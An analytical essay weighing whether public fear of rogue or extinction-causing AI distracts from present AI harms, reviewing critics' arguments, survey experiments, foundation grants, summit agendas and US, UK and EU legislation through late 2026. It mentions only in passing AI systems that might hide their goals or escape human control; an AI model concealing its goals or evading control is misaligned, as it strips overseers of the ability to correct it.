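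Other critics think the danger is unreal, or close to it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the destruction of humanity by AI very unlikely and speculative, and said that putting all the focus on it takes attention away from what matters now. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was blunter in May 2023, just after Hinton left Google. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she complained of "war-game hypotheticals about a thing that is largely kind of made up". She thought people were losing sight mainly of the fact that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves.

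Whittaker also objects on moral grounds. In another interview, quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she argued that people who wait for a threat to everyone, including the most privileged, imply that harm to poor and marginalised people doesn't matter until then. This could be a fair criticism of someone's priorities even if the fear of rogue AI hasn't drawn attention away from present harms, but it supports the distraction claim only if people really are waiting.

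Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) described a different mechanism in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, their reply to the 2023 pause letter. They wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves" with imagined utopias or apocalypses, and listed harms they thought the letter ignored: exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was slightly unfair to the letter, which did mention propaganda and lost jobs. But they also argued that describing software as a powerful mind leads people to trust its output too much, and to hold the machine responsible instead of the company that built it. If that is right, the fear could do damage without using up scarce resources such as attention, because people could discuss both rogue AI and present harms at length and still blame the wrong party.

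Complaints about how much news space fears of rogue AI take up are often about who gets to speak. In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told readers in an editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, one of the editorial's two main charges was that the doomsday story lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and shuts out everyone else. Mollick is likewise shocked by how rarely workers and managers appear in reporting on AI. Both complaints would still apply if a newspaper replaced every article on extinction with an executive's thoughts about jobs.

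One version of the distraction argument concerns research money. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. They add that work on existential risk takes a substantial part of the money for alignment, so nearer problems, such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions, can be neglected. Their second point is stronger because it concerns a budget that both kinds of work could draw on.

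Critics sometimes count money for building AGI as well. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument by Gebru and Émile Torres that billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into a family of ideologies about humanity's technological future, and that this has motivated much of the research aimed at creating AGI. Even if they are right, most of that money came from enthusiasm for AGI. If everyone stopped fearing AGI, investors would still want to build it, perhaps faster.

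On legislators' time, the *Nature* editors claimed that the spectre of an all-powerful machine weakens the arguments for regulating the industry and encourages nations to race each other. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that AGI talk, both hopeful and fearful, gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" about the AI people already use, and that fear of extinction has reduced the policy debate to whether to speed up or slow down. Müller and Spielkamp describe one channel of influence. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's year-long series of forums on AI. This is decent evidence of access, but it doesn't show what the senators would have discussed otherwise.

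### The argument as a piece of logic

Swoboda and colleagues combined complaints like these into one argument that people can check. They present it as a plausible reconstruction and do not claim that any one critic holds all of it.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - more hype about AI and more investment in it;
   - tech executives who dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
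   - AI companies that frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders who aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So the talk distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would lead to any distraction. Investment in generative AI, for example, had grown nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains this growth better, since it could have both attracted investors and made people worry about extinction. Executives have also dominated policy discussions about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the dangers, so their prominence in discussions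 of AI can be explained without a fear of extinction.

The second premise can fail even if all four effects are real. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. A chief executive who dominates a hearing could use it to talk about deepfakes, and a legislature could pass a law on future systems in addition to its other laws. An effect is a distraction only if it uses up something scarce that somebody would otherwise have used against present harms. Investment fits this definition especially badly. More money for AI may well mean more data centres and more intrusive products, but adding to the harm is different from reducing the effort against it.

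Most statements of the distraction claim assume a fixed budget without mentioning it. If the total cannot grow, whatever the fear takes is lost to something else. Suppose instead that the fear raises total attention to AI from *A* to *B* and takes a share *f* of the new total, and that without the fear all of *A* would have gone to present harms. Those harms now get (1 − *f*) × *B*, and they have lost out only if this is less than *A*. To leave them no worse off, the fear must multiply total attention by

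*B* / *A* = 1 / (1 − *f*).

If extinction takes 10% of the attention, the total has to grow by 11%. If it takes 40%, the total has to grow by 67%, and if it takes half, the total has to double. Only growth that the fear caused counts. The interest that ChatGPT created would have existed without the fear, so it belongs in *A*.

Treating attention to AI as fixed is fairly accurate for a committee with twelve days of hearings and room for six witnesses. It is much less accurate for the public, who can give AI more attention by giving unrelated subjects less. Newspapers are somewhere in between. A technology reporter who spends the week on a resignation at Anthropic can't spend it on biased hiring tools, but an editor who sees that readers want articles on AI may hire a second reporter.

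Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer worried about discrimination might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from the training data, which would be useless according to some accounts of existential risk. Their doubts about causation are persuasive, but they rely too heavily on the observation that attention to immediate problems has not fallen and has sometimes grown. As the newspaper example shows, this is compatible with displacement. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

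Other arguments could also support the same conclusion as theirs. Premise 1 lists four effects together, but a critic needs only one that really displaces something. Gebru and colleagues' point about misplaced blame isn't among the four, so it would still hold even if Swoboda and colleagues were right about everything else.

Müller and Spielkamp describe a case where the second premise would be hard to deny. They agree that work on accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other in theory. They think this breaks down when the funders are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. On the longtermist view, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a virtually infinite number of future generations, outweighs any present harm. A funder who reasons strictly this way will give the next dollar to preventing extinction, however large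 the budget becomes. But many people who fear AI don't reason this way, and fear for people who are already alive.

Calling a concern a distraction also implies that it deserves less attention than whatever it displaces. A fire alarm takes attention away from a lecture, but it isn't a distraction if the building is on fire. The philosopher Huw Price objects that *Nature*'s editors took this judgement for granted when they contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that they could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty that such high stakes require. Price accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason to study both kinds of risk together. He used to direct a centre for the study of existential risk, so he isn't neutral, but he is right that critics would have to show both that the fear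 draws attention away from AI's present effects and that the attention was better spent there.

### Why this pair of worries?

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who later won a Nobel prize, made an early and prominent version of the complaint in *The Washington Post* in 2021. He wrote that we should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He wrote mostly about jobs, with some discussion of surveillance and democracy, and ended by advising readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

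The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that Acemoglu's article contained no argument against the danger from superintelligence. He said Acemoglu had gone from "AI is harmful now" to "stop worrying about later", which he compared to citing this year's hurricanes as proof that climate change won't cause famines by 2100. He also pointed out that Acemoglu's own research had found that firms adopting AI hired less for other work, but had found no detectable effect on jobs or wages across whole occupations or industries. The present harm that worried Acemoglu most was still fairly speculative in 2021.

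Some of Alexander's readers suggested a better argument for Acemoglu's position. Public interest in AI is limited, they suggested, so attention spent on superintelligence is unavailable for unemployment or autonomous weapons. Alexander replied the next day in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, asking why nobody argues this way about other issues. Nobody tells people to stop worrying about nuclear war because of the civil war in Ethiopia, or to stop preparing for pandemics because people are dying of pneumonia. Both examples, like the AI debate, compare a huge, uncertain danger with a smaller, obvious one.

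Alexander borrowed a distinction from economics. Two worries are complements if concern about one increases concern about the other, as when a scandal about police violence makes readers more willing to believe that officers also fake evidence. They are substitutes if concern about one reduces concern about the other. Most pairs are neither. Alexander found it suspicious that near-term and long-term AI risk were apparently the only two substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe". He thought they were more likely to be complements, because research that shows how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions could also help people detect whether an AGI is hiding its goals.

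The complaint that fear of rogue AI distracts from AI's present effects resembles complaints in other debates. Climate campaigners have long argued that research into cooling the planet artificially weakens the pressure to cut emissions, and opponents of the war on drugs complain that it draws effort away from treatment. Both complaints seem natural. In each case, one side thinks the other has the wrong remedy or has misunderstood the problem, and many critics of AI safety think the same about that field.

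Alexander thought the argument might work better for money, if a single funder had to choose between the two. A charity for disabled people, for example, can spend its budget on research into cures or on support for people who need help now. But he pointed out that the money for work on superintelligence came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, not from a general "Center For AI". If the fund gave up on AI, he thought, it would probably turn to nuclear war or pandemics, and neither it nor Musk would switch to algorithmic bias. He suspected that critics keep making the argument because they regard the other cause as silly, and so assume that defunding it would do no harm.

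Alexander was probably right about private donors in 2021, but governments have since begun to pay for work on controlling advanced AI. Müller and Spielkamp note that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has backing from governments as well as from companies and philanthropists. A ministry with a budget for AI is much closer to the single funder that Alexander said did not exist, because it could spend the money on controlling advanced systems or on auditing the ones that hospitals use.

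### Rivalry between the two camps

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks Alexander was not cynical enough. In his view, the two concerns compete for status. Acting on the risk of extinction means admitting that the people who warned about it were right, which gives weight to everything else they say. It also lowers the status of prominent doubters such as Gebru, and of the causes they care about. Worries about police incompetence and police corruption don't compete this way because mostly the same people hold both. Byrnes doesn't claim that anyone consciously reasons like this.

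His suggestion explains the bitterness between the camps rather well. It also explains why critics attack a new source of distrust towards AI companies when they could have welcomed it. But critics can fairly reply that a belief can be true whatever makes people keen to assert it. A doctor who finds lead in a town's water supply while everyone else blames a curse has good reason to call the curse a distraction, even without envying the priests.

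The critic can also accept much of what Byrnes says and use it as evidence. If status decides whom broadcasters and committees invite, rivalry is one way displacement happens. Whittaker describes something close to this in her Fast Company interview. She says women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI and were easy to ignore, while Hinton got a hearing as the father of the field. On CNN, Hinton had said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker may be wrong about why he received more attention, but an audience that hears one expert rank another's concerns lower could well do the same.

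*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides a little evidence that the disagreement is about more than rivalry. The study used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists about that risk differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do, but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from failures. This counts only weakly against Byrnes. The study covered the reasons people give in public, and few guests would tell a podcast audience that they were defending their own standing. It also compared optimists with pessimists, which is a different division from the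 one between AI ethics and AI safety.

### What would settle it

Each version of the distraction claim makes a different prediction, so researchers could confirm one and refute another.

| What the fear might displace | Observation that would support the claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read a warning about extinction, assigned to it at random, then care less about present harms | They care as much as before, or more |
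| News space | After a big extinction story, the outlets that cover it most run fewer articles on present harms than other outlets do | The story pushes out articles that have nothing to do with AI |
| Research money and talent | Funders and researchers who take up rogue AI leave work on present harms, or would otherwise have chosen it | Their next choice would have been pandemics, or a job building AI |
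| Legislators' time | Bills on present harms stall where legislators take up catastrophic risk, while similar legislatures pass them | Legislatures that take up catastrophic risk pass as many such bills as similar ones, or more |

The experiment on public concern is the cleanest of these because random assignment supplies the missing comparison. But it tests a single article, whereas Mollick worries about a public that hears of little else for months. Gebru and colleagues' claim about blame needs a separate experiment. Researchers could describe the same accident to two groups, once as the act of a powerful mind and once as the failure of a company's product, and ask each group who should pay. If both groups blamed the company equally, that would be strong evidence against this version of the distraction claim.

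The useful evidence on whether AI safety draws money away from work on present harms is what happens to funding when a donor enters or leaves the field. A large total for AI safety doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone, and donors may flatter themselves when they say what else they would have funded. Comparing legislatures is harder still, because a state that takes up catastrophic risk probably has politicians who are keen to regulate AI of every kind. It may pass more laws on deepfakes than its neighbours even if it would have passed a few more without spending time on catastrophic risk. A researcher would have to compare it with states that were equally keen beforehand, or find one where catastrophic risk reached the agenda more or less by accident.

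## Whether attention, money and law have moved away from present harms

Researchers have tested one version of the distraction claim by showing people warnings about extinction. On the whole, those people did not then worry less about bias or lost jobs. Researchers can't run such experiments on foundations or parliaments, so the evidence on money and law comes from particular decisions and the likely reasons for them. Several of those decisions moved money or law away from present harms, but fear of rogue AI is rarely the best explanation.

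### Public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses beforehand, which made it harder to pick a convenient comparison afterwards.

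Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and the third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

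Participants then rated harms from AI. The February study asked how likely AI was to cause each harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that answers to this question could mix how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened, and in June they asked all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

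| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
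| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more afraid of extinction. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also went up, although only one of those rises is statistically significant. If the fear of extinction were crowding out other worries, most of those estimates should have gone down.

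The exception is the May result on impact, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. That result just misses statistical significance, and it did not recur in June. The June estimate and its unadjusted P value imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's. But the two results differ by more than chance alone would usually produce. June had no British participants, and everyone rated every statement, whereas in May each person rated one statement of each kind. Either difference might matter, so a small effect among British readers remains possible.

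The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, and the experiments don't show whether years of coverage would weaken or strengthen the effect. The result is also hard to apply to the past, because by 2024 most participants had already lived through a year of stories about extinction. If those stories had made people care less about bias, the control group would care less too, and comparing the groups would not reveal the change.

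The ratings also let participants give both kinds of harm a nine, whereas campaigners have to divide limited time between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants about petitions and AI policy, but their test of the distraction claim relies on the three ratings. The test is good evidence that a warning about extinction doesn't make people think bias and job losses are unimportant, but weaker evidence about what people will do.

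Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) later studied action more directly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 15 questions showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children did nearly as well and more consistently, and those about existential risk came last. The abstract slightly exaggerates by saying existential risk came last in every demographic group, since people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

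This kind of forced choice can't show that one worry reduces another, because respondents can only choose one message by rejecting another. It does suggest that extinction motivates the public less than other concerns do. The test came from advocacy groups that want stronger action on AI risks, including extinction, and they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. A campaigner who followed that advice out of fear of extinction would draw attention to present harms. But the fieldwork took place in October 2025, eleven months before Coxon's post passed 100 million views. People may be more willing to engage with extinction now, although reading a post takes much less effort than contacting a senator.

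Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, said in response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the claim about individual opinions, which the paper tests, from the claim about the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and thought that events had supported neither. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, though they were mostly unwilling to cooperate.

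His concession deserves some weight because it went against his earlier position, but his claim about coalitions is an informed judgement, not a measurement. A good example came a few months later, in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Groups worried about catastrophe had opposed the proposal, as had groups worried about children, artists and discrimination. If it had passed, it would have weakened state laws addressing either set of concerns.

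### Searches and news

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, complained that people kept asserting or denying the distraction claim without checking it. He collected five kinds of evidence: policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to AI ethics organisations, and a comparison with environmentalism. He considered each weak, but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt that existential risk had taken attention or resources from present harms. He disclosed that his own work was closer to the safety side.

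Grunewald's search data began in January 2022. He estimated how interest in existential risk affected other searches after allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The copyright result means little, because most people who search for copyright probably aren't thinking about AI. The method also assumes that nothing unmeasured drives several kinds of search at once, an assumption Grunewald admitted was false.

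More recent search data also weaken the claim. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. A topic so rarely searched is unlikely to have crowded out much else. If anything, a present harm got people interested in regulation when talk of extinction had not.

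Those figures stop well before September 2026, when extinction was in the news. Nobody seems to have published a count showing whether the outlets that gave Coxon's resignation the most space then ran fewer articles on present harms.

The midterm elections eight weeks later provide an indirect check. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two, so some of these voters may have been thinking about extinction and others about their electricity bills. But a CBS poll found substantial majorities against a data centre in their own community, both nationally and in every closely fought Senate state. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) reports that ballot measures to restrict data centres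 passed overwhelmingly. Voters evidently still cared about local data centres after two months of talk about the end of the world.

Grunewald found that critics such as Meredith Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring 2023 news stories about AI causing human extinction. This was a reasonable sign that they were not losing their audience. The evidence is less useful now because many academics have since left the site, and later follower counts would mostly reflect their departure.

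The comparison with environmentalism is more an analogy than evidence. Climate change is the larger and more speculative danger, while air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths now. Grunewald found little sign that concern about the climate had held back work on air pollution. Rich countries had mostly taken up climate change after getting air pollution under control, and poor countries had never forgotten about air pollution. However, he thought the few people who cared only about immediate environmental damage resented the attention climate change received. Many more people care only about the immediate harms of AI, which may be why the complaint is louder there.

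### Grants and researchers

The organisations that study present harms did not lose their main donors in 2023. Grunewald looked at two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

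Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may have predated the scare. But later funding supports the same conclusion. In October 2025, ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme for work on how AI affects areas such as jobs, education and democracy. That is more than the $336 million for AI safety that Müller and Spielkamp attribute to Open Philanthropy, but the two figures cover different periods, and neither includes spending by companies or governments.

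These totals don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had feared extinction. Perhaps Humanity AI would have had $700 million. But it seems at least as likely that the fear increased the money for work on present harms, by leading some foundations that disliked the direction of the debate to give more to the other side.

The largest known loss of money for research on present harms began in April 2025, when the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, started cancelling hundreds of grants. It said that work on diversity and misinformation no longer fitted its priorities. The Trump administration objected to the politics of this research and was not trying to move the money to preventing an AI takeover.

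Talent may be harder to replace than money, and the evidence on talent is about how separate the safety and ethics fields are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched more than 100,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Based on keywords, 2,959 were purely about ethics, 2,874 purely about safety, and 609 about both. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

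Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, which is somewhat too strong, since just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. They also stress how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of that concentration comes from how scientists collaborate and has little to do with a quarrel. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp could be connected in five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

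Because the fields are separate, established researchers are less likely to move from one to the other. A specialist in discrimination law who never works with safety researchers probably won't leave to study rogue agents because a foundation offers a grant. Students may be easier to draw away, because they choose a field once, often before they have published anything, and may follow the money or the excitement. The study can't detect students who would have worked on bias but chose safety instead. It does show that research on ethics was still about as plentiful as research on safety after two years of public alarm about extinction, but it excludes journals, company reports and papers that had not been through a conference, where a good deal of safety research appears.

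### International summits

The best argument that attention has moved away from present harms concerns the agendas of international meetings. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that a "visibility gap" has opened between the harms researchers document and the risks governments discuss. They point to the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries agreed principles for advanced AI. In their view, a narrow focus on technical safety and catastrophe has "tended to draw attention away from very pressing social and ethical challenges".

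Their own study reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large general-purpose models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. It shows that scholars had documented a wide range of problems, but it doesn't measure how much time delegates gave to them. Grunewald's count of roundtables at the British summit is more useful for that. Three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights, fairness and similar concerns. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence of crowding out.

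The summit's organisers thought that existing international processes and national laws could deal better with bias and misinformation, and that a global meeting should concentrate on dangers no country could handle alone. This division of work is sensible if the other processes do take up the rest. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues would presumably answer that ministers and journalists attend the summit and not the other processes.

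But the summit probably wouldn't have taken place without the fear of advanced AI. If the alternative was no meeting at all, the summit added a roundtable on present harms. It drew attention away from them only if the same ministers would otherwise have met to discuss AI in hospitals and job centres, or if it set the agenda for what came afterwards. The second possibility is more worrying, since Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say these meetings have influenced much of the international dialogue.

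Later meetings don't fit that worry very well. When France hosted the next full summit in February 2025, it dropped "safety" from the name, and governments talked a great deal about investment. India's summit, a year later, was called the AI Impact Summit. The agenda had moved away from extinction, mostly toward enthusiasm for AI.

Roytburg and Miller also complain that landmark international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness. This seems inconsistent with the first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, which has sections on bias, labour markets, privacy and the environment as well as one on loss of control.

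Fear of losing control of AI returned to diplomacy in September 2026, when 20 governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, list it alongside other decisions from the same month. The European Commission proposed a minimum age of 15 for accounts on social networks and video-sharing sites, and Britain announced a law requiring apps and devices to block nude images for children. The alarm about losing control didn't stop these measures, but officials had been preparing them for some time, so they don't show how it will affect later proposals.

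### What governments decided

**The US executive order of 2023.** President Biden signed his order on AI in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. It made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. It also dealt at length with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction could divert legislators' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Grunewald found that critics concerned with present harms mainly had other objections, such as that the order would be hard to enforce.

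The order might have contained even more on discrimination if nobody had feared extinction. It is equally possible that the alarm that spring moved the White House to issue such a broad order. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended both kinds of protection.

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on deepfakes. They covered sexual images of real people, AI-made images of child abuse, and deceptive election material, though a federal judge later struck down two of the election laws. At the end of that September, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down.

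The deepfake bills became law and the catastrophe bill, SB 1047, did not, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the distraction claim were right. Concern about nearer harms helped to defeat SB 1047. In his veto message, Newsom used a version of the critics' argument, objecting that the bill's rules depended on a model's size and cost rather than on whether people were using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

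A year later Newsom signed laws of both kinds. One required leading developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and another required the makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. He signed more in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, his office announced laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Within two weeks he had also signed 13 bills on children's safety online and seven on the energy and water that data centres use. On 30 September he signed 13 more AI bills, including one that forbids employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers.

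Newsom vetoed several union-backed bills on present harms, including one that would have restricted the replacement of mental health workers with AI. Nothing suggests that he did so to make room for measures against rogue AI. The September signatures are weak evidence, however, because California's legislature finishes its work at the end of August, and legislators had passed all these bills before Coxon's post appeared.

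Over the longer record, California has taken catastrophic risk more seriously than almost any other American state, and has also passed an unusually large number of laws on AI's present effects. Both may only reflect a general enthusiasm for regulating technology, but if concern about catastrophic risk has displaced any laws on present effects, the loss is too small to see against that enthusiasm.

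In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as AI's use in chemical and biological weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has continued to study loss of control, including in its investigation of Mythos 5.

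Of all the decisions here, this one comes closest to what the critics describe, because a public body with a single budget stopped working on a present harm and kept working on rogue AI. But its new remit also covers present harms such as fraud and AI-made images of child abuse, and the government set up a new team with the Home Office to work on such crimes. The government gave national security and economic growth as its reasons for the change. The announcement came just after the Paris summit, where Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign a declaration on inclusive AI, and after a change of mood in Washington had made "bias" a politically awkward word.

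Officials who had to narrow the institute's remit kept the subjects that seemed gravest, so fear of catastrophe probably influenced their choice. It likely displaced some work on present harms, though it is hard to say how much. The institute existed because of worries about advanced AI, and bias had never been its main subject. The loss was real unless another regulator picked up the work, in which case it was small.

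The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge borrowers. These are the systems that people in AI ethics worry about. Most of the duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It also banned apps that use AI to undress people in photographs, from 2 December 2026. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, and the European Commission announced the start of the ban in December.

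The sixteen-month delay to these protections is probably the largest legal setback on this list for efforts to address present harms. The timing also looks suspicious, because the Act's duties for developers of the most capable general models, which cover loss of control, had applied since August 2025. A critic could say that Europe delayed protection against real harms after regulating a hypothetical one on schedule.

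The reasons for the delay don't support that reading, because none of them depends on fear of a rogue superintelligence. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 as part of a package to cut red tape, and argued that companies could not comply because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies that write them had fallen behind on a very large task. Businesses wanted the delay because they found the rules expensive. The ban on undressing apps followed the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, and shows that legislators could still act quickly on a present harm when the public was angry enough.

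Rogue AI has come up even at the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible violations of consumer protection law. It demanded documents on the companies' recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Displacement is easy to imagine here because the commission has a limited number of lawyers. Those reading about the Hugging Face attack can't also be examining chatbots that befriend children, the subject of an inquiry it opened in September 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also now a vice-chair of the president's new task force on advanced AI, which will take up some of his time. There is no public sign that the commission has dropped or slowed a case as a result, but agencies rarely announce it when they do.

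The new investigation may also help with present harms. The FTC is using its ordinary power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. If it establishes that companies must be able to support their public claims about safety, that rule would also apply to a company that calls a companion chatbot safe for teenagers.

**Washington after September 2026**

Solender (2026), *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes one House Democrat as saying that Congress should act "with urgency". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some of his colleagues asked the Speaker to delay the recess until the House passed AI safeguards. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that legislators had no consensus and that the president opposed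 regulation.

The White House chose voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

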